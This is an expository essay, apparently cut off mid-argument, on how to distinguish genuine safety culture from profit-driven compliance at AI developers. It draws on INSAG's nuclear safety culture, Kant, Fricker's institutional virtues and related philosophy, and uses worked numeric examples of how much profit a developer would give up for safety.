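# Telling genuine safety culture from incentive-driven compliance in AI developers

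## What is the difference between safety culture and compliance?

A company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) has a safety culture if it acts safely because its people care about safety. If it acts safely because doing so is profitable, its behavior is incentive-driven compliance. The two often lead to the same decisions, which makes it hard for regulators and others to predict how a developer will act once circumstances change.

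Two imaginary developers have each trained a new model, and testers at each company find that the model can help an amateur break into hospital computer networks. Both companies delay the release by three months to build safeguards, and they publish nearly identical announcements. At the first company, the engineers and their managers think they have no right to impose that risk on other people, and nobody would approve a release without safeguards. At the second, the finance department has calculated that a fine and bad press would cost more than the delay.

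Some invented numbers show why an observer can't tell the two companies apart when waiting is also the more profitable choice. Suppose that releasing at once would bring either company an extra $200 million, but that the fine, the lawsuits and the lost customers would cost it $250 million on average. The second company delays to avoid the expected $50 million loss. The first would avoid the same loss, but that isn't why it delays. An observation favours a hypothesis over its rival only if it is more likely under that hypothesis, and here a delay is about equally likely under both. Even a long run of such delays shouldn't change the observer's odds, as long as waiting was the more profitable choice each time. Now suppose the expected cost falls to $120 million, perhaps because a court has struck down the fine. Releasing at once would then gain either company $80 million on average. The second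 company releases, while the first still waits if its concern for safety is genuine.

Few real companies will match either description. Engineers who would refuse to ship a dangerous model can work for a board that considers only costs. If the board delays the release because it fears they will resign, it is responding to an incentive, even though the engineers hold the values themselves. So "the staff would not accept the risk" describes a safety culture only if the people who make the decision would also refuse to accept it, or at least treat the staff's refusal as a reason in itself rather than another expense.

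### Where the term comes from

The nuclear industry faced this problem first. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its summary of the post-accident review meeting. INSAG expanded on the idea in a 1988 report on basic safety principles for power plants. The industry adopted the term, but its meaning stayed loose and nobody had guidance on how to assess it. To fix this, INSAG wrote a third report, the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), also known as INSAG-4.

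INSAG defined safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that makes sure nuclear plant safety issues get, "as an overriding priority", the "attention warranted by their significance". The definition covers both the framework that management builds and how people at every level respond to it. The framework consists of a written policy, clear lines of responsibility, enough money and staff, and an internal unit that scrutinises safety practice and answers to senior managers. People's response to it is whether they ask questions, stop when something looks wrong and report their own mistakes.

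INSAG specified that "overriding" meant an operator's policy should make clear that safety comes before production targets and project schedules when they conflict. It also said managers should take opportunities to show that they mean this, for example when talking to staff who are worried that a safety problem is delaying a plant's restart. An AI developer that has finished a model but not yet released it is in much the same position.

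The report also suggests how safety culture differs from compliance. INSAG wrote that good practices are essential but "not sufficient if applied mechanically". People also have to carry out their safety duties with thought, sound judgement and a sense of accountability. A plant can therefore follow every rule and still fall short of the definition if its staff do so without thinking.

INSAG expected every organisation to respond to its description of safety culture by saying, "But this is what we do already". It argued that attitudes, though invisible, have visible effects, and it supplied questions to help organisations look for them. For example, do staff follow procedures strictly even when a quicker method is available? Do colleagues respect a person who takes safety seriously? INSAG meant these questions as an aid to self-examination and warned against using them as a yes/no checklist.

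That answer is incomplete, because a company intent on avoiding penalties would also write the policy, fund the review unit and insist on the slow procedure, at least where an inspector might notice. The traces can distinguish a careful organisation from a careless one, but they are much less useful for determining why an organisation is careful.

INSAG saw incentives as compatible with safety culture. It said that legislation provides the national basis for that culture, told managers to reward good safety attitudes, and warned against bonuses that depend on output alone. It accepted discipline for gross negligence, so long as the threat does not lead people to hide errors. A developer that faces fines, or pays bonuses for safe work, may therefore have an excellent safety culture. The difference between culture and compliance is whether the developer's safe conduct depends on those fines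 and bonuses.

INSAG's definition is still in use, in a broader form. The IAEA's 2016 wording, reproduced in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), refers to "protection and safety" in general, where the original referred to nuclear plants. The IAEA (1998) conceded that, although the definition was widely known, nobody had adequately summarised how to apply it. Outside the nuclear industry, *What is safety culture?*, a guide from Britain's rail safety body, RSSB, finds no universal definition and lists several competing ones, including the Confederation of British Industry's "the way we do things around here". That definition is too loose here because it also fits a company that takes care for money. For AI developers, this section uses a narrower version of INSAG's definition, in which safety culture is the set of shared values and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives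 safety in its decisions.

### What can produce safe conduct without it

Incentive-driven compliance is safe conduct that an organisation keeps up because doing so serves its interests, counting all rewards and penalties. "Compliance" here covers more than obeying the law, and it doesn't imply that the conduct is fake. The second developer in the example does delay its model and build the safeguards, and the hospitals are just as safe for those three months.

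The law is the most obvious source of incentive-driven compliance, since a regulator can fine a developer or order a product off the market. People harmed by a model can also sue. Lawsuits work more slowly, but a developer may respond to the prospect of one long before anyone files it. Customers can be stricter than regulators or courts, because a bank or a hospital that doubts a model can decline to use it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that uncertainty about whether AI systems are trustworthy can deter people from deploying them even where they would do good. A developer that can remove that doubt can therefore gain business.

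Investors have a stake in safety too, because a disaster could wipe out the value of their shares. Recruitment matters more than in most industries if the researchers a developer most needs will work only for a company they consider responsible. A scandal can damage a developer's reputation with customers, investors and job applicants all at once.

These pressures can produce a great deal of safety, but other pressures work against it and can outweigh them. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a review of what AI developers could learn from past technological disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) point out that organisations often see safety work as adding cost and delay, so incentives draw effort away from it and towards making the product do more. They also describe a hazard similar to INSAG's "mechanical" practice, in which people go through the motions of risk management as an end in itself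 and no longer reduce any risk. A company that responds only to incentives will slide into this wherever outsiders reward the paperwork and can't see the result, but it has reason to do the work properly if they can.

### The honest shopkeeper

Immanuel Kant described the individual version of this problem in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He imagined a merchant who charges everyone, including children, the same fixed price. The merchant treats his customers honestly, but in a busy market a prudent merchant would do the same out of self-interest, so his honest prices are not sufficient reason to believe that he acts from a principle of honesty. Velleman, a later philosopher writing on the *Groundwork*, adapts the case to two shopkeepers who are much like the two developers. One gives correct change to attract customers, while the other would like to shortchange people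 and refrains only because it is forbidden.

Kant told his readers the merchant's motive, but in real life nobody tells us. He argued that experience can never establish with complete certainty that a dutiful act came from duty alone, and that even honest self-examination may miss a hidden impulse of self-love. Similarly, a company's staff could sincerely tell an interviewer that safety comes first and still be wrong about what motivates them. This is a serious worry, but less so for an assessor than for Kant, who wanted certainty that a motive was pure. A regulator needs only a fair estimate of how a developer would act if the penalties went away, and can accept somewhat mixed motives.

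Kant's other examples suggest how to get such an estimate. He described a man who enjoys helping people and then falls into a grief so deep that the troubles of others no longer touch him. If he tears himself out of it and helps anyway, he does so from duty. The method is to take away the convenient motive and see whether the conduct survives. (Kant drew a harsher conclusion than anyone needs to draw about companies. For him, help that flows from sympathy had no moral worth. A developer whose engineers happen to like careful work has no less of a safety culture for that.)

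The philosopher Miranda Fricker has moved the question from persons to organisations. She asks when a group such as a jury or a research team has a virtue of its own, a good trait for which the group itself deserves credit. Her account yields two conditions for a company, which one can call the stability condition and the ethos condition:

- The company's good conduct would persist when it conflicts with profit, including in conflicts that have not yet happened.
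- The company's shared ethos, meaning the stable motives and values that its members hold one another to in their roles, explains the good conduct.

The second developer fails the first condition, which Fricker (2013), in *Epistemic justice as a condition of political freedom?*, applied to a "green business" that would drop its ecological values for a greater profit. The ethos condition is needed because conduct can stay steady for reasons unrelated to caring. Fricker argues in *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?* (2009) that a group earns credit only if it acts well because of its good motive or skill, not by lucky accident. Her cases are mostly committees, juries and police forces. Nobody appears to have published an application of her conditions to AI developers, so applying them here extends her work and needs its own justification.

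### Why outsiders must largely take a developer's word

The main public evidence about how an AI developer handles dangerous models is its safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. One edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI testing nonprofit METR, compares three such policies and shows the usual pattern. The developer runs tests designed to draw out a model's full capabilities, typically during training, before release and after release. It commits that if a model shows more worrying capabilities, it will guard the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy) against increasingly skilled thieves and put in place safeguards that make misuse much harder. The policy also sets conditions for halting deployment and development if these protections are not good enough.

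Both imaginary developers could have identical documents of this kind and cite them when they announced their delay. A framework states what a company intends, but outsiders mostly have to rely on the company to learn whether it ran the tests properly, what the tests showed and who argued for release.

Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading AI developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. In several respects, AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. They argue that more openness would help only to a limited extent, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They propose audits, which they define as rigorous verification by a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information.

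The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes third-party assessors who apply their own methods to a model from those who review how the developer carried out its own tests and whether its conclusions follow. The second kind of review can catch sloppy reasoning, but it still begins from tests that the developer chose and ran.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which assesses AI companies on their safety practices, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. It also found that these documents sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who has the authority to decide. The timing doesn't prove that the companies were merely complying, because a developer with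 a strong safety culture would also publish before a legal deadline. The gaps may be more informative, since a framework without numerical thresholds or a named decision-maker gives outsiders very little to hold the company to.

Developers have also proposed binding external rules for themselves, and the proposals differ on who could stop a release. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's suggested federal framework, observes that the evaluator in OpenAI's framework could not block a deployment. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails its tests, an approach modeled on American aviation regulation. That power might well make releases safer, but it would also make developers' motives harder to judge, because any developer under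 threat of a government block would have to hold back its model, whatever its motives.

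## Can a company have virtues of its own?

Fricker's two conditions apply to a company only if it can have a motive and deserve credit for acting on it. The idea that it can is odd, because a company has no mind and the only motives in it seem to belong to its staff. If companies can't have motives, then "this developer cares about safety" is either a loose way of talking about its staff or false.

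In *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?*, Fricker argues that institutions can literally have virtues. She starts with a juror who remarks after a trial that the jury was fair-minded. The juror could mean that enough of the individual jurors were fair-minded, or that the jury was fair-minded as a body. If the juror adds that trial by jury is a just system, the juror is talking about the formal structure, the rules that any set of jurors would follow. Praise for an AI developer's safety culture could similarly refer to its researchers, to how the company acts as a whole, or to its published safety framework.

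### Why a group's traits are not just its members' traits

The simplest theory of group traits, summativism, holds that a group has a trait if and only if all or most of its members have it. This works for some groups, such as buyers of Swedish cars. Calling them safety-conscious means only that enough of them are. Fricker argues that the theory fails as a general account, because a group can have a trait that its members lack, or lack a trait that they all have.

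Cases where people change when they get together don't quite prove Fricker's point that a group can have a trait its members lack. She imagines a football team of uncompetitive people who become fiercely competitive when they play for their club. A summativist can reply that each player really is competitive during the match, even if it is out of character, and that the team's competitiveness is just the sum of theirs.

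Fricker therefore relies on a different example, the committee of an amateur dramatics society. The society takes up the town hall and all the parking places on Thursday evenings, so as local residents the committee members wouldn't mind if it closed. But as committee members, they have committed themselves to its survival and work for it wholeheartedly. Fricker calls such roles "practical identities", a term she takes from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, and the same person can approach a decision differently in each role. The committee's devotion can't be the sum of its members' devotion as private individuals, because they have none in that role.

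Fricker's debating society also has a trait that its members lack, but no role explains it. The members are all thoroughly prejudiced, but their prejudices balance out, so the debate as a whole is neutral. She calls this an "invisible hand" case. A jury could reach a fair verdict in the same way, but Fricker thinks it would deserve no credit and have at most a "shadow" version of the virtue, because none of the jurors was responding to the demands of fairness.

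An AI developer could be cautious in this accidental way. Suppose its sales team plays down every danger to protect bonuses, while its security team exaggerates every danger to protect its budget. The managers compromise between the two and for a year get the level of caution about right. The company would look careful to outsiders, but its caution could disappear as soon as the head of security left.

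Baddorf and McKay (2024), in *A Theory of Collective Virtue*, point out that such a balance need not be an accident. A legal system might reliably select jurors whose biases cancel out. Baddorf and McKay would count the resulting fairness as a collective virtue, perhaps of the legal system rather than the jury. This is convincing if somebody designed the system to be fair and keeps it that way, since the designers then supply the motive that the jurors lack. Baddorf and McKay also allow for a balance that nobody intended, which is harder to accept because nobody would have a reason to restore it if it shifted.

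### Joint commitment, passengers and stowaways

To explain how people can acquire a motive together that they lack privately, Fricker borrows the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's idea of joint commitment. People make a joint commitment when each openly shows willingness to pursue a goal with the others "as a body", and they all know this. Each is then entitled to rebuke anyone who drops out, or at least to ask why. If two people agree to go for a walk together and one jumps on a passing bus, she owes the other an explanation.

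Fricker counts this as a virtue only if the members commit to a good end because it is good, and the group reliably achieves it. Her example is a research team that agrees to run its experiments one more time, just to be sure. A member who has moved on to something else by Monday morning will have to answer to the others. The members pool their wills, and the group behaves about as coherently as one person would, without needing a group mind.

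Fricker drops the requirement about motive for some virtues. She describes a night watch of four soldiers who each look in a different direction because they were trained to, and who have never thought of doing it any other way. If they reliably spot the enemy, the watch has the virtue of vigilance, which is a skill. She thinks kindness and compassion depend mainly on the agent's attitude, while vigilance and honesty depend mainly on performance.

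Only some of the safety work at an AI developer depends on motive. A team could be excellent at finding dangerous capabilities in a model without caring much about the public. Motive matters more in deciding what to do about those capabilities, because a team that finds every danger doesn't protect the public if it can be paid to keep quiet. Safety culture concerns how much weight an organisation gives to safety, so it depends at least partly on motive.

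The philosopher de Rooij has also objected to joint commitment, which seems to require every member of the group to share the good motive. Fricker relaxes this requirement with the example of an appointments committee on which a few members resolve to promote equal opportunities. The others, whom she calls passengers, don't particularly care as individuals but go along with the idea in their committee work. If the committee reliably achieves equal opportunity, the whole committee has the virtue, although the members who took the lead deserve more of the credit. Even a committee made up entirely of passengers can have the virtue if its institution has effective procedures and the members follow them in the right spirit.

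A stowaway is a member who doesn't go along with the group at all. If the committee has one, then strictly speaking the virtue belongs only to the other members and not to the committee. A stowaway in a vicious group can be admirable. For example, an officer who refuses to join in the racist "canteen culture" of a police station doesn't share the group's collective blame.

Fricker is not entirely clear about what a passenger has to do. In one place she says it is enough to act "minimally" in line with the good motive, but the passengers in her example go along "for broadly the right reasons". By the looser standard, an executive who delays dangerous models only because he fears a fine would be a passenger, and a company full of such executives could count as virtuous. Only the stricter standard separates safety culture from incentive-driven compliance.

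On Fricker's account, procedures can't have virtues by themselves. She argues that a child protection service's procedures aren't literally negligent, even if they include no way to pass on cases when a social worker falls ill, because procedures have no will and can't earn praise or blame. They are the "skeleton" of the institution, and the institution has virtues or vices only when people act through them. Good procedures are still vital because they encourage people to act well. An AI developer's safety framework is part of its skeleton, so even an excellent one isn't a virtue until people act on it.

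### When the staff and the board disagree

Two more imaginary AI developers illustrate these distinctions. At Sorrel, the staff care about safety but the board doesn't, and at Birch it's the other way around.

On Fricker's account, Sorrel could still have the virtue even if its directors privately don't care about safety, provided they take it seriously in the boardroom as part of their job. The members of the dramatics committee likewise work for a society they find a nuisance. If the directors approve delays only when delays cost little, the virtue belongs to the staff alone. Birch has the virtue if its staff follow the board's safety procedures in the right spirit, but not if they follow them only to avoid dismissal.

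These verdicts seem sensible, but the rule about stowaways is too strict for a large organisation. A developer with 3,000 employees will always have somebody who doesn't go along, and one cynical payroll clerk shouldn't be enough to deprive the whole company of a virtue.

Byerly and Byerly, in *Collective Virtue*, avoid this problem by making virtue a matter of degree. They define a virtue as a disposition to behave in certain ways in the right circumstances. On their account, a group has a virtue to the extent that its members, in their role as members, have the matching disposition. They object to Fricker's reliance on commitment because people can commit to being careful and then show no interest in doing it.

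They also reject her requirement that the group reliably achieve its end. If being cautious partly consists in reliably avoiding errors, they argue, then saying that a team avoids errors because it is cautious explains nothing. Reliable behaviour can also hide the underlying disposition. They imagine a magician who casts a spell on a fragile glass every time it falls, so that it never breaks even though it is still fragile. In the same way, a developer that would release a dangerous model if it weren't for the threat of a fine is still reckless, even if the threat works every time.

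Byerly and Byerly also argue that a virtue can belong to the group itself, because it can survive a change of staff. A cautious research team may well stay cautious after replacing a member. If the team didn't overstate its findings, its caution explains this better than facts about the particular members do, since different people would probably have behaved the same way. This is plausible if the team trains newcomers in its habits, but less so if a company's caution depends on a few people who could all resign soon.

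Byerly and Byerly give one version of their definition in terms of the members' dispositions and another in terms of the group's own, and the two can conflict. If Sorrel has 3,000 caring employees and nine indifferent directors, a simple headcount of members' dispositions would make it look very safe. But Sorrel's own disposition is to release dangerous models whenever that is profitable, because the directors decide. At Birch, the same headcount would make the company look less safe than it is. Anyone applying the definition therefore has to give more weight to the people who control the decision, and Byerly and Byerly don't discuss this weighting.

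### Is it only the members after all?

The philosopher Sean Cordell thinks Fricker has not found a virtue of the group. He accepts that the dramatics committee's devotion isn't the sum of what its members feel as private residents, but says it could still be the sum of what they feel as committee members. He concludes that group virtue is just the attitudes individuals have in their roles, and that good procedures are valuable features of an organisation but not virtues.

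On this view, once someone has described the attitudes of Sorrel's staff and directors and the company's rules for making decisions, there is no further question about whether Sorrel itself is virtuous. The same goes for Birch. The view has a practical advantage, because anyone who wants to fix a careless company needs to know whether the fault lies with particular people or with the rules.

Cordell also doubts that a group can reflect on the value of its own traits, as a virtuous person can. Baddorf and McKay answer that an individual's reflection might count as the group's if it plays the right part in the group's decisions. Even if a group can't reflect in this way, they say, a company is much closer to a person than to a knife, which can be sharp but not virtuous.

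Cordell is probably right that the example of the dramatics committee doesn't settle whether a group can have virtues of its own. An assessor doesn't need to settle this, because Fricker's two conditions still make sense if a "shared ethos" is only the motives that people have in their roles and hold one another to.

Konzelmann Ziv (2012), in *Institutional virtue*, also ties group virtue to individuals, but she demands more of them. She argues that an institution deserves no special credit for fulfilling the duties it exists to fulfil, so a genuine institutional virtue must be able to move it to go beyond them. Her example is the fire brigade at Fukushima, which faced exceptional danger from radioactive contamination. She finds it implausible that cowards could have done this by acting brave in their role, because a role doesn't require that much. The individual firefighters had to be willing.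 She argues that joint commitment can't explain their bravery either, because it entitles people to rebuke anyone who fails to comply, and nobody deserves blame for not going beyond their duty.

The point about duty applies better to a fire brigade than to a company. A company that exists to make money does more than fulfill its purpose when it gives up revenue for safety. Byerly and Byerly add that good conduct that comes easily to one institution can still deserve praise if it is hard for institutions in general.

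In place of joint commitment, Konzelmann Ziv uses a model of consensus by Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner. Each person starts with a view and gives everyone, including himself or herself, a weight that reflects how much he or she trusts their judgement. Each person's weights add up to 1. In every round, each person's new view is the weighted average of everyone's previous views:

new view of person *j* = (weight *j* gives person 1 × view of person 1) + (weight *j* gives person 2 × view of person 2) + …

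Suppose an engineer at Sorrel wants to delay a model by 12 weeks and a director wants to delay it by 2. In each round of discussion, the engineer gives her own view a weight of 0.8 and the director's 0.2, while the director gives his own view 0.6 and hers 0.4. After one round they want 10 weeks and 6 weeks, after two rounds 9.2 and 7.6, and they eventually agree on about 8.7. But if the director gives the engineer's view no weight, he stays at 2 weeks and she gradually moves down to 2 as well. If opinions change this way, Sorrel's staff could lose their concern for safety if they keep deferring to a board that ignores them. Birch's staff could likewise acquire their board's concern, and Birch would then gain the virtue through the change in its staff.

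This is a useful warning about deference, but it is less clear how the model produces a virtue. People can average the length of a delay, but it isn't obvious what they would average for bravery.

### If it works like an agent

Christian List and Philip Pettit take nearly the opposite approach, asking whether an organisation works like an agent, whatever it is made of. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) defines an agent as something that has states representing how things are and how it would like them to be, and that acts on the world in line with both. Even a thermostat meets these conditions in a minimal way. A moral agent can also judge whether its choices are right or wrong and act on those judgements. List argues that a company with suitable procedures could do this, and that it is fit to be held responsible if it also has the relevant information and control over its choices.

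A vote on workplace safety shows how a group's judgement can differ from its members' judgements. In Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016), three employees are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety measure. Each will support it only if the danger is serious, the measure would work and the sacrifice is bearable. A majority accepts each condition, but all three employees reject the measure. That can happen only if each of them doubts a different condition:

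| | Serious danger? | Would it work? | Bearable cost? | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Employee 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the group votes on the conditions and then draws the logical conclusion, it will buy a safety measure that none of its members supports. List and Pettit, in *Group agency and supervenience*, conclude that a rational group's judgement on a question can't, in general, be a function of its members' judgements on that same question. Konzelmann Ziv objects that virtue isn't a matter of voting or inference. The objection seems fair, because the example shows how a group could reach an unexpected belief about safety but not how it could come to care about safety.

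List uses the *Herald of Free Enterprise* to show why it can help to treat a company as an agent. The car ferry sank in 1987 and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the operating company, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List argues that a company can bear its own responsibility, in addition to any borne by the managers who carried out its decisions, the directors who authorised them or the people who designed the organisation.

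A company can be responsible without being virtuous. Sorrel, for example, would be fully responsible for a reckless release. On List's conditions, a company's goals are whatever steers its decisions. If the board's view of costs steers Sorrel's decisions, Sorrel pursues profit, however much its staff care about safety. Birch pursues safety as long as its procedures reliably turn the board's judgement into action, even if the staff follow them without enthusiasm.

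Baddorf and McKay apply similar reasoning to virtue. They doubt that companies literally have beliefs or desires, but think a company can have a virtue if it has a fairly broad and stable disposition that closely imitates a person's. They adapt a case by the philosopher Kendy Hess in which everyone at a company called ACME wants to protect the environment. Six people, one after another, choose or adjust a plan for a new production line, for example to cut costs, improve efficiency or protect workers. Every change is reasonable, but the finished line pollutes a river. Baddorf and McKay call ACME careless because the way it makes decisions doesn't take account of environmental effects that aren't obvious. Cordell could reply that this is a fault in the rules, not a vice. Either way, the fact that everyone in a company cares about safety doesn't show that the company is safe.

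Baddorf and McKay also reverse the case. Most or perhaps all of the employees don't care about the environment, but the company carefully follows a policy of checking for problems and correcting them. They call this company virtuous and think Fricker can't explain why, since the employees never jointly committed to anything. Fricker could reply that some of the employees may be passengers. If they aren't, it matters a great deal why they follow the policy. A board that cares about rivers would have reason to defend the policy when someone proposes to scrap it to save money. If everyone follows it only because a regulator fines polluters, the company may have no reason to keep it once the fines stop.

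## What should hold when safety costs money?

Fricker's green business fails the stability condition because it would "ditch the values to pursue the greater profit" as soon as the two conflicted (quoted in de Rooij, 2022, *Group Character*). Fricker denies that the business has the virtue, even if it has never polluted a river and never gets the chance to profit from polluting one, because its commitment to ecological values isn't "fairly resilient". A resilient commitment lasts over time and withstands opposing motives.

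Many people who promote green business hope that it won't conflict with profit. *The Business Case for Sustainability* (2024) describes this hope as an alignment between a company's social and environmental results and its financial ones, and presents proof of it as the "holy grail" of research on organisations and the environment. Such proof would lead chief executives all over the world to change their practices out of self-interest. That would benefit the environment, but it wouldn't test whether a company would keep to its values when doing so costs money.

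### The price at which a company gives way

Fricker gives no numbers, but it is easy to make her condition exact. Let *g* be the extra profit that a company expects from the less safe option after subtracting every expected penalty, including lost customers and damage to its reputation. An incentive-driven company takes the safe option only if *g* is zero or less. A company that values safety for its own sake will also give up some profit for it, up to an amount *V*, so it takes the safe option as long as *g* is no more than *V*. The two companies act differently only when

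0 < *g* ≤ *V*

Suppose a developer would lose $200 million in sales by delaying a dangerous model for three months. If it releases the model immediately, there is a 30% chance that the regulator finds out and the penalties come to $1 billion. The expected penalty is $300 million, so *g* is −$100 million. Then the regulator loses most of its inspectors and the chance falls to 5%, which cuts the expected penalty to $50 million and raises *g* to $150 million. A rival then announces a similar model, so the delay would cost $850 million in sales and *g* rises to $800 million.

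| Gain from releasing at once | Expected penalty | *g* | Incentive-driven developer | Developer with a *V* of $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $300 million | −$100 million | Delays | Delays |
| $200 million | $50 million | $150 million | Releases | Delays |
| $850 million | $50 million | $800 million | Releases | Releases |

The law is the same in every row, so a developer's conduct can change even when the law doesn't. The last row also shows that a large enough conflict can make the two developers look the same. Someone who saw only that row might conclude that both were indifferent to safety, even though one would have given up half a billion dollars for it.

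Each decision a developer makes at a positive *g* sets a limit on its *V*. If it delays a release at a *g* of $150 million, its *V* is at least $150 million. If it later releases a similarly dangerous model at a *g* of $800 million, its *V* is below $800 million.

These limits hold only if the observer uses the developer's own estimate of *g*. If outsiders put the chance of a penalty at 5% and the developer's lawyers put it at 30%, outsiders will think a delay sacrificed $150 million while the developer thinks it saved $100 million. Reputation can also make a profitable choice look like a sacrifice, but over a longer period. A developer might give up $200 million this year to become known as the careful one, expecting hospitals and banks to bring it $300 million of extra business later. An incentive-driven company would make the same investment.

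### Which conflicts count

Most of the conflicts that the stability condition covers will never happen. In *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that several of the most valuable things people give each other depend on what they would do in such situations. *Restating the claims* (2018), part of his reply to five critics, summarizes the argument. A person is honest with someone only if he tells her the truth and would also have told it in a range of other situations, including ones where a lie would have been convenient. Similarly, love requires care that would have continued if things had gone differently, and respect requires restraint of the same sort.

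Pettit includes even very unlikely situations. He borrows an example from Oscar Wilde's comedy about a man called Jack, whose beloved might dislike the name. If a woman would stop caring for her partner on learning that he had a name she disliked, she doesn't love him now, however small the chance that his name will turn out to be different.

Pettit argues that whether to care as much about unlikely situations as about likely ones depends on what decides which situation comes about. When nature decides, as with a virus, people sensibly want to make the bad outcome less probable, so they get vaccinated. When another person's will decides, they also want to be secure if that person changes his mind, which is why people are glad of the law's protection even among neighbours who wish them well. Similarly, a friend who would leave as soon as the friendship became inconvenient is a fair-weather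 friend, even if it never becomes inconvenient.

A developer chooses whether to release a model, so Pettit's argument seems to apply. Even so, if penalties will stay high in 99 of 100 plausible futures, an incentive-driven developer will delay release in all 99, and a regulator with few inspectors may have more urgent problems than the hundredth. But the odds partly depend on the developer. A company that is careful only because of a fine has reason to lobby against the fine or move the work to a country without one, while a company that would delay anyway has less to gain from either. Treating the hundredth future as bad luck, like a virus, would therefore understate the risk.

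In *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?*, Fricker asks only that a group be reliable over an "appropriate" span of time and contexts. Pettit is more helpful about the exceptions. A person doesn't have to provide a benefit if the reasons for it have gone, if other considerations outweigh them, or if something prevents the person from acting on them. So a developer does nothing wrong by releasing a model after better tests show that it can't help anyone break into a hospital. It might also be right to give an unfinished model to hospitals' security staff during an attack that only this model can stop. And if thieves publish the model's weights, the developer had no choice about that release.

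Profit alone can't be one of the weightier considerations. If it were, every company would pass, because the green business could say that greater profit had outweighed its values. The things profit pays for are harder to dismiss. An executive under pressure can usually cite jobs, medical research or the argument that a careful developer serves safety by keeping up with careless rivals. An assessor can ask whether the executive would accept the same reason from a competitor.

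### How large a sacrifice is enough

"Fairly resilient" doesn't specify how high *V* must be. Accepting any positive amount would clearly set the bar too low, since a developer that would give up only $10,000 to prevent a disaster would qualify. Requiring an unlimited *V* would stop developers from ever releasing anything, because one more month of testing would nearly always remove a little more risk. INSAG's definition doesn't require an unlimited *V*, despite the phrase "overriding priority", because it calls for the attention that a safety issue's significance warrants, and some issues aren't very significant.

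One possible standard comes from companies that put ecological goals at the centre of their mission. ACCA, an accountancy body, studied such companies, starting from the assumption in earlier literature that they seek a sufficient return while other companies seek the maximum. By this standard, a developer that earns $1.6 billion a year and needs $1 billion of it to pay its staff and build its next model should be willing to give up the other $600 million for safety.

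But this standard depends on how rich the developer is and not on how dangerous its model is. A developer with no money to spare could release anything and still meet it. It makes more sense to start with the harm to the people at risk. Suppose that releasing the model without safeguards adds a 6% chance of an attack that would do $10 billion of harm to people outside the company, for an expected harm of $600 million. A developer with a *V* of $500 million would release the model at a *g* of $550 million, imposing more expected harm on others than it gains for itself. Its *V* is too low, though not by much. The same *V* would be more than enough for a model with an expected harm of $20 million.

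By this standard, *V* should be at least as large as the expected harm to outsiders. Comparing only the size of companies' sacrifices can mislead, because the amount of risk removed also matters. A developer that gives up $500 million to remove a 1% chance of a disaster is treating the disaster as if it cost $50 billion, but only $5 billion if the same sum removes a 10% chance.

The standard is hard to apply because nobody can estimate these chances well for a new kind of model, and because some of the harm would be deaths, which people are rightly reluctant to price. There is also a moral objection that patients never agreed to bear the risk, so a developer has no right to impose it merely because its own gain is larger. For these reasons, expected harm is better used as a minimum for *V* than as permission to release whenever *g* exceeds it.

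Pettit's work suggests a different worry, that a company with any price at all has already failed. He argues that a loving or honest person adopts a "deliberative perspective" from which some options never come up for consideration. A true friend doesn't work out each morning whether the friendship is still worth keeping. But *V* is the point at which the company's conduct would change, and a company can have such a point even if nobody there has ever thought about it.

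Pettit is still right that habits of thought matter. If a company compares *g* with the danger separately for every model, its managers get repeated chances to talk themselves into underestimating the danger. They face that temptation less often if nobody involved would propose releasing a model that had failed its safety tests.

### Must a virtuous company accept bankruptcy?

Suppose a developer is so short of money that a three-month delay would force it to close. Pettit excuses people who can't act on their good dispositions, but this developer is able to delay the model and then close. Its only possible excuse is that closing is too much to ask.

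People do accept such excuses from one another. A cashier who hands over the money at gunpoint hasn't shown that she is dishonest. But a company's closure doesn't kill anyone. Its staff lose their jobs and its investors lose their money, which can be very hard on them, though many will find other work or have other investments. A restaurant that can stay open only by serving spoiled meat ought to close, however large its overdraft. Nobody would expect it to close, though, rather than wait a month to replace a worn stair carpet.

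So a virtuous company must accept bankruptcy in some cases, depending on the danger to other people. If delaying would wipe out a developer worth $2 billion, *g* is close to $2 billion. Few models would be dangerous enough to require that sacrifice under the expected-harm standard, but the most dangerous ones might.

Companies close to bankruptcy also deserve more scrutiny, because penalties have less effect on a company that can't pay them in full. A 30% chance of a $1 billion penalty is an expected loss of $300 million for a healthy developer, but only $9 million for one with $30 million left. An incentive-driven developer would therefore become less careful as its money ran out, even if the law and the inspectors stayed the same.

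Owners can also limit *V*. Directors may be willing to give up $500 million, but if shareholders would replace them for giving up more than $100 million, the company's *V* may in practice be closer to $100 million. ACCA's researchers also began with the proposition that mission-led organisations don't believe in listing on a stock exchange.

### Values that a board can drop

De Rooij doubts that Fricker's account can provide the stability she asks for. He imagines a tobacco company whose greedy executives have misled the public about smoking for decades. When their bad reputation begins to hurt profits, they rename the company Honest Tobacco. Their publicity firm has warned them that honesty for money's sake will backfire, so they jointly commit the company to honesty for its own sake. Privately, each executive agrees to this only because it is good for business.

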